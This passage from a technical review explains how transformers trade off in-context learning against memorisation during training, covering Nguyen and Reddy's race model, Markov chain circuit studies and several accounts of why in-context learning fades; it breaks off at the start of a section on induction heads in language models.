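Memorising slows both equations through $c_1$, because an item the network already labels correctly produces almost no gradient. The two parts share no weights in this model, but they compete to reduce the same errors. At first this competition is one-sided, because the attention term in the loss is of order $1/N$ and so the memorising part learns almost as if attention weren't there.

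### When in-context learning arrives

While $w$ is small, we can leave out $c_2w$. Dividing the second equation by the first then gives $db/dw=w$, so $b=b_0+w^2/2$ if $b$ starts at $b_0$ and $w$ at zero. Substituting this into the first equation and integrating over all positive $w$ gives

$$\int_0^t c_1\,dt'=N\,e^{-b_0}\int_0^\infty e^{-w^2/2}\,dw=N\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\;e^{-b_0}.$$

With an unlimited supply of items there is nothing to memorise, and $c_1$ stays at ½. The onset time is then

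$$t_{\text{ICL}}\approx N\sqrt{2\pi}\,e^{-b_0}.$$

These equations match those Muşat and colleagues derived for an induction head, except that $2N$ replaces $2N^2$ because the network here has to search only once.

The starting value of $b$ strongly affects how long in-context learning takes to appear. For $N=100$, the formula gives about 152 units of time if $b_0=0.5$ and about 413 if $b_0=-0.5$. Solving the equations numerically with $c_2w$ included gives about 160 and 480, so the formula's times are slightly too short, especially for the lower $b_0$. A unit of time corresponds to a fixed number of training steps, which the theory doesn't determine. When $b_0$ is strongly negative, the wait grows even faster as $b_0$ decreases, in proportion to $Ne^{-2b_0}$.

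For a limited number of items, Nguyen and Reddy define

$$I_K(t)=2\int_0^t c_1\,dt'.$$

The effective training time $I_K$ grows more slowly as the network memorises. It grows at the normal rate while $c_1=½$ and at a tenth of that rate when $c_1=0.05$. In-context learning appears when $I_K$ reaches $t_{\text{ICL}}$. If the network memorises everything, $I_K$ levels off at a final value $I_K(\infty)$, and if this is below $t_{\text{ICL}}$, the network never learns in context.

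The equations also allow for a capacity limit. If the network can't memorise all the items, some errors always remain, so $I_K$ grows without bound and in-context learning eventually arrives. The equations alone therefore don't determine whether speed or capacity decides the outcome, because that depends on whether $I_K(\infty)$ is finite for the network in question.

No existing theory predicts $I_K(\infty)$, so Nguyen and Reddy measured it. They trained feedforward networks without any attention to memorise between 500 and 50,000 items. It was finite throughout this range and grew as $K^{0.7}$, so ten times as many items took about five times as long. Setting it equal to the onset time gives the threshold in task diversity:

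$$K^*\propto\left(Ne^{-b_0}\right)^{1/0.7}\approx N^{1.43}e^{-1.43\,b_0}.$$

A longer context slows in-context learning, so the data must contain more items before in-context learning can win.

### Six tests on the original transformer

Nguyen and Reddy tested six predictions on the transformer they had started from, with all its weights free:

| Prediction | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The threshold grows as $N^{1.43}$ | Training at many values of $N$ and $K$ | Exponent of 1.41 |
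| The onset time is proportional to $N$ | About 100 random starts per length, with new items at every step | The median time grew linearly |
| Some runs take far longer than most | The same setting | Long-tailed distributions at every length |
| Near the threshold, in-context learning arrives early or never | About 250 random starts near the threshold, up to about 450,000 steps | Two groups with few runs in between |
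| Once in-context learning has appeared, the losses on in-context and memory questions determine each other | Runs in which in-context learning later faded | A close match to the predicted curve |
| Sequences with equally many labels of each kind make failure more likely | About 20 random starts for each $K$, with $N=100$ | Far more failures and a much higher threshold |

The most impressive result is the exponent of 0.7. It came from networks that were never given a context, yet it predicted how the threshold in a different network depends on context length $N$. This dependence is also evidence against capacity as the explanation in this case. The number of labels a network can store has no obvious connection with $N$, so a capacity limit would give roughly the same threshold for short and long contexts. However, the theory predicts only how the threshold scales, and its absolute size has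 to be measured.

In a two-layer transformer, the onset time again grew linearly with $N$, and its distributions again had broadly long tails. These measurements used at least 29 random starts for each length. The linear growth doesn't conflict with the quadratic law for induction heads, because the tokens in this task already combine items with labels, so the second layer doesn't depend on the first to attach them.

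The times depend exponentially on $b_0$, so normally distributed starting values give a skewed distribution with a long tail. Many other mechanisms would also give a skewed distribution, so this result is weaker evidence for the model. Earlier experiments had already shown that networks near the threshold end up either memorising or learning in context. In the model, this happens because the clock runs fast at first and then levels off, so a network that doesn't learn in context early has little chance of doing so later.

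The relation between the two losses tests the assumption that scores add. Soon after in-context learning appears, the loss on new items with a match in the sequence is about $e^{-w}$. If the match is missing, attention settles on some other item, whose label is wrong half the time, and the average loss is about $w/2$. The loss on memory questions should therefore be

$$L_{\text{IWL}}\approx-\tfrac12\ln L_{\text{ICL}}.$$

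For example, a loss of 0.01 on in-context questions corresponds to a loss of about 2.3 on memory questions. After memory has taken over, the same formula holds with the two losses exchanged, and neither version has a fitted constant.

In the last test, each training sequence contained exactly 50 labels of each kind. No label is then more common than another, and $e^bw$ in the loss becomes $(e^b-1)w$. The starting point becomes a saddle, and one path down the loss from it leads to in-context learning. On the other path, $b$ and $w$ are both negative, so the network attends less to the matching item and answers with the opposite of the labels it does attend to, which is slightly better than guessing. Some of the trained networks got stuck in poor solutions. As in Reddy's earlier experiments with equally many labels and pairs, an easy first step mattered for learning the harder one.

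These results support the model well for this task and this small network, but it is less clear that the exponent of 0.7 applies elsewhere. An exponent below 1 means that each item needs fewer presentations when there are more items to memorise. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) found a much stronger version of this effect in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*. They trained transformers on 100,000 random sequences of 100 bits, some much more frequent than others. The networks became better at memorising as they trained, and they memorised a second, entirely new set of sequences faster than the first. The largest one-layer model learned some of the new sequences from a single presentation.

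The rate of memorising grew as a power of training time, with an exponent between about 2 and 6. If it grew the same way for equally frequent sequences, the time to memorise $K$ of them would scale roughly as $K^{0.3}$ or less, and the threshold would rise far more steeply with context length. This rough extrapolation suggests that memorisation should be measured separately for each kind of network and data. Nguyen and colleagues found that larger models memorise faster and that their capacity grows in proportion to their number of weights, at about 0.5 to 1 bit per weight.

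### Four ways to predict a Markov chain

A task with more possible strategies complicates the picture of a single race. A Markov chain is a random sequence in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. A table of these probabilities, called the transition matrix, defines the chain. Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of chains with ten states each. The number of chains is the task diversity $K$. They found that a mixture of four strategies could reproduce the networks' predictions almost perfectly:

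| | Uses only how often each state occurs | Uses which state follows which |
|---|---|---|
| Learns from the sequence | Predicts each state in proportion to its frequency so far | Predicts the states that have followed the current one so far |
| Recalls a training chain | Identifies the chain from the frequencies, then recalls its transition matrix | Identifies the chain from the transitions, then recalls its transition matrix |

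The strategy at the top right is the best possible in-context learning for new chains. If the current state has occurred 20 times before and was followed by state 7 in 9 of them, the network gives state 7 a probability of $(9+1)/(20+10)$, or one third. The 1 and 10 are added because all transitions are considered possible before there is any evidence. The strategies in the bottom row also work in context, because the network uses the sequence to identify the chain, but they fail on chains that weren't in the training set.

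In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) reproduced these four phases and traced the circuit behind each. They replaced the signal along one internal connection at a time with its average and measured how much the predictions changed. Then they kept only the important connections and checked that the reduced network still worked.

All networks begin by predicting from frequencies, with the first attention layer averaging the sequence. Networks trained on few chains then learn to identify the chain, first from its frequencies and later, gradually, from its transitions. In networks trained on many chains, an induction head forms abruptly, and they predict from the transitions in the sequence.

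The circuit that recalls a chain from its transitions was new. The first attention layer attends to the previous state, and a feedforward layer encodes each pair of neighbouring states. The second attention layer averages these codes over the whole sequence into a task vector, which summarises which chain produced the sequence. A second feedforward layer, the decoder, combines the task vector with the current state to predict the next state. When Gibson and colleagues took the task vector from a sequence of chain B and inserted it while the network was processing a sequence from chain A, the network predicted according to B's transition matrix. This is direct evidence that the vector encodes the chain's identity. With 64 and 128 chains, the reduced circuit was less complete and needed many more connections to work well, but swapping the task vector still had the same effect.

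### How fast the induction head forms

To explain the abrupt change to in-context prediction, Gibson and colleagues simplified the transformer for an unlimited supply of chains. The ten states are then interchangeable, which leaves eight numbers and a set of position preferences. Only two of them drive the transition: $\delta$, the strength of attention to the previous state, and $\beta$, the strength of matching. Near the frequency-based solution they obey

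$$\frac{d\beta}{dt}\approx\frac{I\,H_N}{3N}, \qquad \frac{d\delta}{dt}\approx\frac{F_1}{3N}, \qquad H_N=1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1N\approx\ln N+0.58.$$

The constants $I$ and $F_1$ depend only on the chains, and $F_1$ is about 0.08 here. Both are positive, so the network moves steadily towards the induction head instead of stalling at a saddle. This continues until attention becomes sharp and the loss suddenly drops.

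Two weak statistical regularities cause this drift. First, a chain is slightly more likely than chance to return to the state it was in two steps earlier, so attending to the previous state helps predict the next one. Second, states that often follow the current state tend to appear just after earlier occurrences of it, so the running average at those positions contains slightly more of the current state than usual. Training therefore rewards matching even before the first layer has learned anything.

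$\beta$ grows faster, so it sets the formation time. This time is proportional to $N/\ln N$ when the network predicts only the end of each sequence, and to $N/(\ln N)^2$ when it predicts every position, as language models do. Going from 256 to 1,024 states makes formation take 3.2 times as long in the first case and 2.6 times as long in the second, whereas a quadratic law would make it take 16 times as long. The growth is probably slower than quadratic because each of the ten states recurs throughout a sequence, while the useful pair in the earlier task occurred only once.

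Gibson and colleagues confirmed the role of the drift by redrawing the second-to-last state of each sequence at random, which removes the tendency to return. In the simplified network, as the equations predict, $\delta$ then grew only through $\beta$, as $t^2$ instead of $t$, while $\beta$ still grew as $t$.

The formation-time law holds less widely:

| Network | Optimiser | Positions | Agreement with the law |
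|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified transformer | Gradient descent | Relative | Yes |
| Transformer with free weights | Gradient descent | Relative | Yes, for both kinds of training |
| Transformer with free weights | AdamW | Relative | No; the time barely depended on length when every position counted |
| Transformer with free weights | AdamW | Rotary | No |

The network here encodes relative positions as learned numbers that it adds to its attention scores, while rotary encoding rotates the vectors that attention compares. AdamW rescales updates, which can cancel the effect of length on speed. The transformer that showed the four phases used AdamW and rotary encoding, so the theory explains why its induction head forms abruptly but doesn't predict how long this takes. In the cases that agreed with the theory, the curves also had two fitted constants, and over a limited range $N/\ln N$ is hard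 to tell from $N$ raised to a power slightly below 1.

### A first threshold set by speed

At about 94 chains, the network switches from recalling chains to forming an induction head. Of 64 networks trained from random starts at this number, some formed one early and the others still had not after 50,000 steps. This resembles the result for item-label pairs, and Gibson and colleagues explain it similarly. They assume that the network mixes the predictions of two circuits, $\theta\pi_a+(1-\theta)\pi_b$. Training raises $\theta$ if circuit $a$ is currently the better predictor, and $\theta$ also multiplies the gradient that circuit $a$ receives. A small early lead therefore grows, and the other circuit stops learning even if it would have been better in the end.

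They tested this by changing the learning speed of each circuit separately. Cutting the gradient on previous-state attention to a tenth slowed the induction head and roughly doubled the threshold. Giving the second feedforward layer the identity of the chain that produced each sequence sped up memorising and raised the threshold about tenfold. In both cases, the other circuit learned at nearly its usual speed when tested at a $K$ where it dominates.

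Slowing the induction head is the cleaner experiment because it doesn't change what the network can represent, so it could not have moved a capacity limit. Revealing the chain makes memorising easier as well as faster, because the network no longer has to work out which chain produced the sequence. This matters because state frequencies become a poor guide to the chain when there are many chains. With enough of them, even identifying the chain from state frequencies as well as possible gives worse predictions than in-context learning. The race account correctly predicted the direction of both shifts, but it gives no formula for their size.

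### A second threshold set by what the network can store

With somewhat more than 94 chains, the network first learned in context and later switched to recalling memorised chains. The time between the two grew rapidly with the number of chains, $K$. Gibson and colleagues fitted it with a curve proportional to $(K_2^*-K)^{-2}$, which becomes infinite at about 7,000 chains. They also found that with more than about 256 chains, each network eventually memorised only some of them. This share fell as $K$ grew, and a straight line through it reaches zero at about 5,000 chains. The two estimates of where memorisation stops are fairly close, but both are extrapolations, and no experiment could show that a network would never memorise however long it trained.

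The picture is then as follows:

| Number of chains | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Below about 94 | The network recalls chains and never forms an induction head |
| From about 94 to between 5,000 and 7,000 | It learns in context first and recalls chains later |
| Above that | It should keep learning in context |

To find out what limits memorising, Gibson and colleagues built a small model of the recall circuit alone. It encodes pairs of neighbouring states, averages the encodings and decodes the result. The model could beat in-context prediction only up to a certain number of chains. A deeper encoder hardly changed this limit, but removing one of the decoder's two hidden layers cut it about tenfold, to around 100, and a longer task vector raised it steeply. Identifying a chain is therefore fairly easy, but turning its identity into the right probabilities is difficult.

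This supports the idea that the limit is on what the decoder can represent, with some reservations. The full transformer's decoder has only one hidden layer, yet its estimated threshold is in the thousands, so the small model doesn't reproduce the transformer's actual threshold. Each run also ended after 400,000 steps, so a decoder that learns very slowly would look the same as one that is too small.

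Nguyen and Reddy treated speed and capacity as alternative explanations. In their network the evidence favours speed, because the feedforward part could memorise far more than the threshold of 10,000 items. The Markov chain results suggest that both can matter in one network. Speed determines which solution the network finds first, and capacity determines whether memorising can later replace in-context learning. An experiment that stops early will mostly show the threshold set by speed.

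*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports a similar pattern in transformers that learn linear regression from examples. Above a certain task diversity, networks kept moving closer to both the memorised and the general solution over 100,000 steps, and at 256 and 512 tasks they approached the memorised solution faster. Raventós and colleagues had claimed that above this threshold, more training only brings a network closer to the general solution.

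The Markov chain results also weaken the assumption that memorising and in-context learning happen in separate parts of the network. Both of the strategies that use transitions need the first layer to attend to the previous state. The recall circuit can even generalise by itself. With enough training chains and a task vector of at least about 100 numbers, one for each possible transition, the small model predicted new chains almost as well as an induction head would. Task diversity can also have an effect without a race between circuits. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, Bai and Huang (2026) solved the training of a linear attention model with a single weight matrix, which has no separate circuits to compete. If this model trains on fewer tasks than it has weights, the data don't determine some directions in the weights, as in the linear models of grokking.

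## Why can in-context learning fade after it has appeared?

Some of the transformers that learned to predict Markov chains in context later went back to recalling chains they had memorised. Singh and colleagues had found this kind of reversal in 2023 in networks that labelled handwritten characters. It was more surprising in those networks because they could solve every training sequence by looking up the label among the examples. Singh's group tried several ways to make in-context learning last. Deeper networks lost it at much the same rate. Training on more kinds of character raised peak in-context accuracy and made the later fall gentler. Training on more images of each character also raised the peak but made the fall steeper. When a character's frequency was inversely proportional to its rank, the peak came much later, and with a still more uneven distribution the networks never learned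 in context. Replacing the images with word vectors from language models made both the peak and the fall come earlier.

L2 regularisation was the only change that seemed to stop the fading. It penalises the squared size of the weights and acts much like weight decay. Singh and colleagues tried it because the fading looks like grokking in reverse, in that the network replaces a general solution with a less general one. Researchers have since proposed four explanations for the rise and fall of in-context learning, and they disagree about what such a penalty does.

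### A penalty on attention

Nguyen and Reddy's two-variable model of the race between memory and attention also describes what happens after attention has won. By then, attention goes almost entirely to the matching item, and $w$, the weight of the copied label, is large. If the memorising part gives the right label a score of $\phi$, the total score is $\phi+w$ and the loss is approximately the average of $e^{-(\phi+w)}$. Nguyen and Reddy added a penalty of strength $k$ on $w$ alone:

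$$L\approx c_3e^{-w}+\frac{k w^2}{2}, \qquad \frac{dw}{dt}=c_3e^{-w}-kw.$$

Here $c_3$ is the average of $e^{-\phi}$, the loss that memorisation has left for attention to remove. It starts near 1 and falls as the network memorises. Memorisation is slow at this stage, because attention already answers most questions correctly. At $w=3.4$, for example, the factor $e^{-w}$ slows it about thirtyfold. This gives $w$ time to settle where the two terms balance, at $we^w=c_3/k$. The solution is

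$$w=W\!\left(\frac{c_3}{k}\right),$$

where $W$ is the Lambert function, defined as the inverse of $we^w$. With $k=0.001$, the copied label loses its influence as follows:

| $c_3$ | $c_3/k$ | $w$ | Probability that attention alone gives the right label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 3.4 | 97% |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.57 | 64% |
| 0.00001 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 50% |

In-context learning therefore fades by the time $c_3$ has fallen to about the size of $k$. In feedforward networks that Nguyen and Reddy trained separately, $c_3$ fell below 0.00001, so even a weak penalty would eventually make in-context learning fade.

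Accuracy on new items could collapse sooner. In a rough argument, Nguyen and Reddy assume that the memorising part gives new items scores as large as those of familiar items, but with random signs. Once these scores exceed $w$, they determine the answer, and accuracy drops to 50%. With $k=0.001$, this happens when $c_3$ is about 0.05 and $w$ is still about 2.9.

If $k=0$, $w$ keeps growing, ever more slowly, and in-context learning never fades. Fading in the model therefore requires a penalty that falls mainly on attention. In the simulation that showed fading, the weight decay was 0.001 on the two attention strengths and only $10^{-10}$ on the memorising part. The full one-layer transformer also lost in-context learning only when Nguyen and Reddy penalised its attention weights more heavily than the rest. Stronger decay on attention made in-context learning fade sooner, and with too much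 decay the network never learned in context. These runs confirm the direction of the effect but don't test the Lambert formula.

People rarely train networks with such uneven penalties, and in the 2023 experiments regularisation made in-context learning last longer. Nguyen and Reddy reply that a penalty on all the weights affects every part of a network, so its effects are hard to separate. Storing the labels of 1,600 kinds of character may well take more weight than copying a label from the examples. A uniform penalty would then favour copying, as weight decay favours the more efficient circuit in grokking.

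### Two strategies that share a layer

In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) examined what replaces in-context learning when it fades. They trained a transformer with two attention layers and no feedforward layers on images of 12,800 characters, each with a fixed label. Each sequence contained two labelled images and a third for the model to label. One of the labelled images always showed the same character as the third.

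To see which strategy the network relied on, Singh and colleagues swapped the labels of the two examples. Early in training, the network followed the swapped labels, as in-context learning would. Later it gave the label it had learned for the character, but rarely unless that label appeared in the sequence. When that label was absent, the network's accuracy was 0.08%, hardly better than the 0.008% expected from guessing. When it was present but attached to the wrong image, the network preferred it to the other label 98.7% of the time. The researchers call this strategy context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL). The network remembers which label belongs to a character, but can only choose among labels it sees in the sequence.

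The two strategies use the second layer in nearly the same way, to attend to a label and copy it. They differ in the first layer. For in-context learning, each label attends to the image before it, as in any induction head. For CIWL, each label attends to itself, and the second layer picks the label that was paired with the character in training.

Singh and colleagues showed this by combining layers from different points in training. When they joined the final second layer to a first layer from any point after the initial plateau, the network behaved as it originally had at that point. When they kept a first layer and replaced its second layer with later versions, the balance between the strategies stayed the same. The second layer therefore hardly changed while the network switched strategies.

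The shared layer also helps explain why in-context learning appears at all. Singh and colleagues reshuffled the labels for every sequence, so that only in-context learning could work, and the network got stuck on a long plateau. When they gave it the second layer from a finished ordinary run, it learned quickly. That layer might have helped because it had been through a phase of in-context learning, so they repeated the test with second layers from a network whose data allowed only CIWL. These also helped, but only when taken after between about 10 million and 32 million training sequences. Earlier versions had not learned enough, and later ones had probably become too specialised.

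CIWL helps in-context learning form but doesn't seem to depend on it. When Singh and colleagues prevented the first layer from attending to the previous token, in-context learning never appeared, but CIWL formed at about the usual time. They called this mixture of cooperation and competition "coopetition", a term from game theory.

Their mathematical model extends their 2024 loss on a product of three vectors. It has four vectors, whose targets carry stars:

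$$L=\Bigl(\lVert a^*\!\otimes b^*\!\otimes c^*-a\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2+\mu\Bigr)\,\lVert d^*\!\otimes b^*\!\otimes c^*-d\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2+\alpha\,\lVert a\otimes d\rVert^2.$$

The symbol $\otimes$ denotes the table of all products of the vectors' entries. In-context learning and CIWL both need $b$ and $c$, which represent the shared second layer, but in-context learning also needs $a$ and CIWL also needs $d$. The first term multiplies the two strategies' errors, so learning either strategy makes it small. The constant $\mu$ is the disadvantage in-context learning has even when it is perfect, and $\alpha$ penalises the network for using $a$ and $d$ together.

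Singh and colleagues gave $a$, $b$ and $c$ 20 entries each and $d$ 160, because longer vectors take longer to learn. They set both constants to 0.1, and chose all these values by hand to represent what they had seen in the transformer. In the simulation, in-context learning appears first and then fades as $d$ catches up. From some random starts, the model never left its initial plateau.

A smaller version shows why $\mu$ matters. Hold $b$ and $c$ at their targets and replace $a$ and $d$ by single numbers that should each reach 1. Gradient flow then gives

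$$\frac{da}{dt}=2(1-a)(1-d)^2-2\alpha ad^2, \qquad \frac{dd}{dt}=2\bigl[(1-a)^2+\mu\bigr](1-d)-2\alpha a^2d.$$

Suppose in-context learning is complete, with $a=1$ and $d=0$. If $\mu=0$, both rates are zero, so in-context learning persists. If $\mu=\alpha=0.1$, $d$ grows and gradually pushes $a$ down, which leaves more error for $d$ to remove. $a$ takes roughly 30 units of time to fall below one half, whereas without competition it could have grown to one half in 0.35 units. If $\mu$ is only 0.05, $a$ settles at about 0.97, so in this version in-context learning can survive a small disadvantage.

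In the simulation of the full model, CIWL also briefly got worse just as in-context learning was nearly complete. Singh and colleagues hadn't designed the model to do this, but when they went back to the transformer's loss curves, they found that CIWL had worsened in a similar way. This is better evidence for the model than its match to the overall rise and fall, which they had built it to reproduce. They don't fully understand why CIWL briefly gets worse.

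Singh and colleagues reasoned that in-context learning ends up at a disadvantage because it has to match the query image to a different image of the same character, while CIWL matches it to a label that never varies. They used the model to predict that if one of the examples were identical to the query image, $\mu$ should be close to zero and in-context learning should last. It did last in the two-layer network. It also showed no sign of fading in a 12-layer network with feedforward layers and eight examples per sequence, though in-context learning fades slowly at that size, and the comparison network had lost only part of it when training ended.

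This prediction gave Singh and colleagues a way to control the fading. It supports the role of $\mu$ more than that of the shared vectors, because any model in which the strategy with the lower loss eventually dominates would make the same prediction. The model also doesn't account for the result in a two-layer network with feedforward layers and only five images per character, where in-context learning faded and later came back.

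### A trade-off between fit and complexity

Circuits play no part in the explanation by Wurgaft and colleagues, in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*. They compare a network with two ideal predictors. The memorising predictor assumes that every sequence comes from one of the $K$ training tasks, and the generalising predictor assumes only that the task comes from the same distribution as the training tasks. They then treat the network's output as a mixture of the two, with a share $p$ for the memorising predictor. After $t$ training steps,

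$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\gamma\,t^{\,r}\,\Delta L-\ln 2\,\bigl(C_M^{\beta}-C_G^{\beta}\bigr).$$

$\Delta L$ is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is on the training tasks. $C_M$ and $C_G$ are the complexities of the memorising and generalising predictors. Wurgaft and colleagues estimate them by compressing the code and data that each predictor would need. The memorising predictor has to store every task, so $C_M$ grows with $K$. The exponent $r$ is less than 1 because they assume a network learns less from each example as training goes on.

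Early in training $t^{\,r}$ is small, so complexity decides and the network generalises. Evidence for the memorising predictor then builds up until it outweighs the complexity, at

$$t^*=\left[\frac{\ln 2\,\bigl(C_M^{\beta}-C_G^{\beta}\bigr)}{\gamma\,\Delta L}\right]^{1/r}.$$

With more tasks, the memorising predictor is more complex and has a smaller advantage in loss. The power $1/r$ magnifies both effects. If $r$ were 0.5, doubling the fraction in brackets would make in-context learning last four times as long.

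Wurgaft and colleagues fitted $\gamma$, $r$ and $\beta$ to some of a transformer's outputs and predicted the rest. They did this for linear regression, classification and a task in which the network estimates the proportions of colours in an urn from balls drawn from it. The formula explained 97% of the variance in the outputs for regression and did about equally well on the urn task. It also predicted that the time to fading would grow faster than the number of tasks. This was true on the urn task, although the last two measured times were longer than predicted.

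The urn task only requires counting, so a network can generalise on it without an induction head. With a moderate number of urns, transformers still generalised first and memorised later, which suggests that fading doesn't depend on competition with an induction head.

The formula achieves this close agreement with only three constants, but it doesn't explain how training builds either of the two solutions. It describes only their shares, and the researchers had to identify the solutions beforehand. It also assumes that the size of a predictor's compressed file reflects the effort a transformer needs to implement it, which Wurgaft and colleagues identify as a crucial weakness. For example, they found that wider networks memorise more readily, but they could only describe this by fitting $\beta$ separately for each width, with smaller values for wider networks.

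The formula also lacks the capacity limit that Gibson and colleagues inferred for Markov chains, beyond which in-context learning should never fade. In the formula, $t^*$ is finite whenever memorising has any advantage in loss.

### Generalising as unfinished memorising

Turnbull and Simon (2026) give the most recent explanation, which does not involve competition. In *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, they studied in-context linear regression. Each sequence contains $N$ examples $(x_i, y_i)$ followed by a new input $x$. Each $x_i$ is a list of $d$ random numbers, and $y_i=\beta\cdot x_i$ plus noise. The vector $\beta$ is the task, and the training data contain $K$ different tasks.

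Turnbull and Simon used kernel machines, which predict the answer to a new sequence from its similarity to training sequences. The measure of similarity never changes, so a kernel machine can't learn new features or build circuits. It can still approximate complicated functions with enough data, and the kernels they considered learn simple polynomials first.

On the training tasks, the best possible strategy is to memorise them. Turnbull and Simon expanded this memorising solution into polynomials of the numbers in the sequence. The part of degree one applies the average training task, $\mu_\beta$, to the new input. The important part of degree three is

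$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}y_i\,(x_i\cdot x),$$

which estimates the task from the examples. It works for tasks that were never in the training data. If the training tasks vary equally in all directions, a machine that has learned only these parts infers, on average, the task

$$\hat\beta\approx\mu_\beta+\frac{N}{N+d+1}\,(\beta-\mu_\beta).$$

The fraction is 0.96 with 96 examples and 3 dimensions, so the estimate is nearly right, but it is only 0.64 with 16 examples and 8 dimensions. Polynomials of higher degree then move the estimate towards the nearest training task. The degree-five part depends on how skewed the set of training tasks is, and the degree-seven part depends on its kurtosis, which measures how common extreme values are compared with a normal distribution. Both are zero for a normal distribution, so the solution that generalises best doesn't need these parts.

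On this account, a network generalises to new tasks because it has not finished memorising the training tasks. Its error on the training tasks falls throughout training, while its error on new tasks falls and then rises.

The predicted errors closely matched measurements on up to 50,000 training sequences, without any constants fitted to the learning curves. The rise in error on new tasks comes much later, so to observe it Turnbull and Simon trained only the final weights of a network with 8,192 fixed random features. With eight tasks, its error on new tasks dropped between 100,000 and a million sequences and rose again after about ten million. To reach that many sequences, they used a special kernel that omits the terms the solution doesn't need.

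If the shape of the set of tasks is what matters, a few well-chosen tasks should be enough. Turnbull and Simon used four tasks in three dimensions, chosen to average zero and vary equally in every direction. A network with fixed features learned to solve new tasks almost perfectly and had not started to memorise after more than 800 million sequences. This was a single run, and they expect that the network would have memorised eventually.

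They tested the same idea on a 12-layer transformer, which can learn features. Every version had 256 training tasks with the same average and the same spread:

| Training tasks | Overall size of the kurtosis | Result over 300,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn at random | 5.2 to 5.7 | Generalised, then memorised |
| 128 tasks and their negatives, kurtosis reduced | 2.4 | Generalised for longer, then memorised |
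| 128 tasks and their negatives, kurtosis removed | Below 0.002 | Kept generalising |

The clearest comparison is between the two paired sets of tasks, because neither was skewed, while the randomly drawn tasks were. The paired sets differed mainly in kurtosis, and the network memorised only the set that had it. This is strong evidence that transformers use these higher-order statistics to memorise, as the kernel theory predicts. It also supports the order of events, but the theory did not predict the step at which the transformer would start to memorise.

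The experiment is also hard to reconcile with the trade-off between fit and complexity. In the paired sets, half of the tasks determine the other half, so they take less information to store than 256 random tasks. This should make memorising easier, yet the network memorised them later or not at all. The complexity account could still be right if memorising also had a smaller advantage in loss, but Turnbull and Simon report only slight differences between the memorising solutions. Computing $t^*$ for these sets would test this directly.

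### Where the explanations conflict

Much of the disagreement about weight decay comes from differences between the tasks. In Nguyen and Reddy's task, the sequence contains an exact copy of the item in question, so in-context learning can answer every training question and fades only if there is a penalty on the weights. In regression and Markov chain tasks, memorising has an advantage of its own. Gibson and colleagues point out that recognising a familiar chain takes a shorter sequence than estimating an unfamiliar one. Turnbull and Simon's transformers memorised even without weight decay. Memorising also has an advantage with handwritten characters, because matching different images of a character is harder than recalling its label. When the images were identical, this difficulty disappeared and in-context learning lasted, as it did in Nguyen and Reddy's task without the penalty.

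All these results fit a simple rule, in which the network eventually adopts whichever solution has the lower loss, penalties included. The rule doesn't explain how the network gets there, and it can't decide between the four mechanisms. Other interventions could:

| Intervention | Nguyen and Reddy | Singh and colleagues | Wurgaft and colleagues | Turnbull and Simon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove every penalty on the weights | No fading | Fading if $\mu$ is large enough | Fading if memorising fits better | Fading |
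| Use exact copies in the examples | Fading only with a penalty | No fading | No fading if both predictors fit equally well | Not covered |
| Make the labels impossible to memorise | In-context learning appears sooner | It appears later or not at all | Not covered | Not covered |
| Reduce kurtosis but keep the number of tasks | Not covered | Not covered | Depends on complexity and loss | Later fading |

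Nguyen and Reddy assume that memory and in-context learning are independent, but Singh and colleagues found that they share a layer. Both groups have made memorising impossible, with opposite results. Nguyen and Reddy's transformer learned in context without difficulty when it saw new items at every step, whereas Singh and colleagues' network got stuck when they reshuffled its labels.

The networks differ enough that both findings could be right. Nguyen and Reddy's transformer has only one attention layer, so it has no second layer for the strategies to share. They also used only two labels, and a sequence of 100 examples almost always contains both, so their tests couldn't distinguish ordinary recall from CIWL. A better comparison would give their transformer two layers, separate tokens for items and labels, and many more labels, and train it separately with permanent and reshuffled labels.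 In-context learning should appear sooner with reshuffled labels if the strategies are independent, and later if they share a layer.

A rise and fall in in-context learning isn't evidence of competing circuits, because the kernel machines show the same pattern and have no circuits. But a transformer could use circuits to compute the same polynomials, and Gibson and colleagues traced distinct circuits for memorising and generalising in their Markov chain networks. Turnbull and Simon restrict their analysis to linear regression with normally distributed inputs. Labels for handwritten characters are arbitrary, so there is no equivalent of skewness or kurtosis to vary, and the two accounts don't directly conflict on that task.

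The two accounts differ on whether memorising builds on generalising. In the kernel account, the memorised solution contains the general one as its largest part. In Singh and colleagues' network, CIWL formed even when they blocked in-context learning, so it was not built on the general solution. To test which description fits a transformer trained on regression, one could block in-context learning there too, by finding the attention heads that estimate the task from the examples and disabling them after the network has memorised its training tasks. Its answers on those tasks should stay mostly accurate if separate circuits do the memorising, and get much worse if memorising is a correction added to the general solution.

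## Do the predictions hold for language models trained on text?

Researchers have tested almost all of these models on small networks and synthetic tasks. Michaud and colleagues compared the quanta hypothesis with language models, and Baherwani and colleagues traced sudden changes in language models to particular attention heads, but neither group used a differential equation to predict when a jump would occur. Nguyen and Reddy leave open whether their results carry over to larger models, which may contain many more circuits, or to natural tasks, where it is hard to separate memorising from generalising. The best evidence on timing comes from one group that fitted a formula for when induction heads form in models trained on text.

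### Induction heads in text

In 2022, Olsson and colleagues linked induction heads to a sharp improvement in in-context learning, which coincided with a small bump in the training loss. To change when the heads formed, they built the first head's contribution into the attention calculation, so that a single layer could hold the whole circuit. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recounts that one-layer models then learned in context, which they otherwise never do, and deeper models made the transition earlier. A small model with a product of factors predicts an earlier transition when one factor is in place from the start. But the experiment came before the small models of induction heads, so it did not test a predicted time.

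In a replication published with the 2022 paper, Tom Lieberum found likely induction heads in the openly available GPT-2 and GPT-Neo language models. Lieberum had also seen networks easily learn induction from synthetic sequences of only four tokens, and suggested that the minimum length depends on how useful induction is for the data.

### A formula for when the heads form

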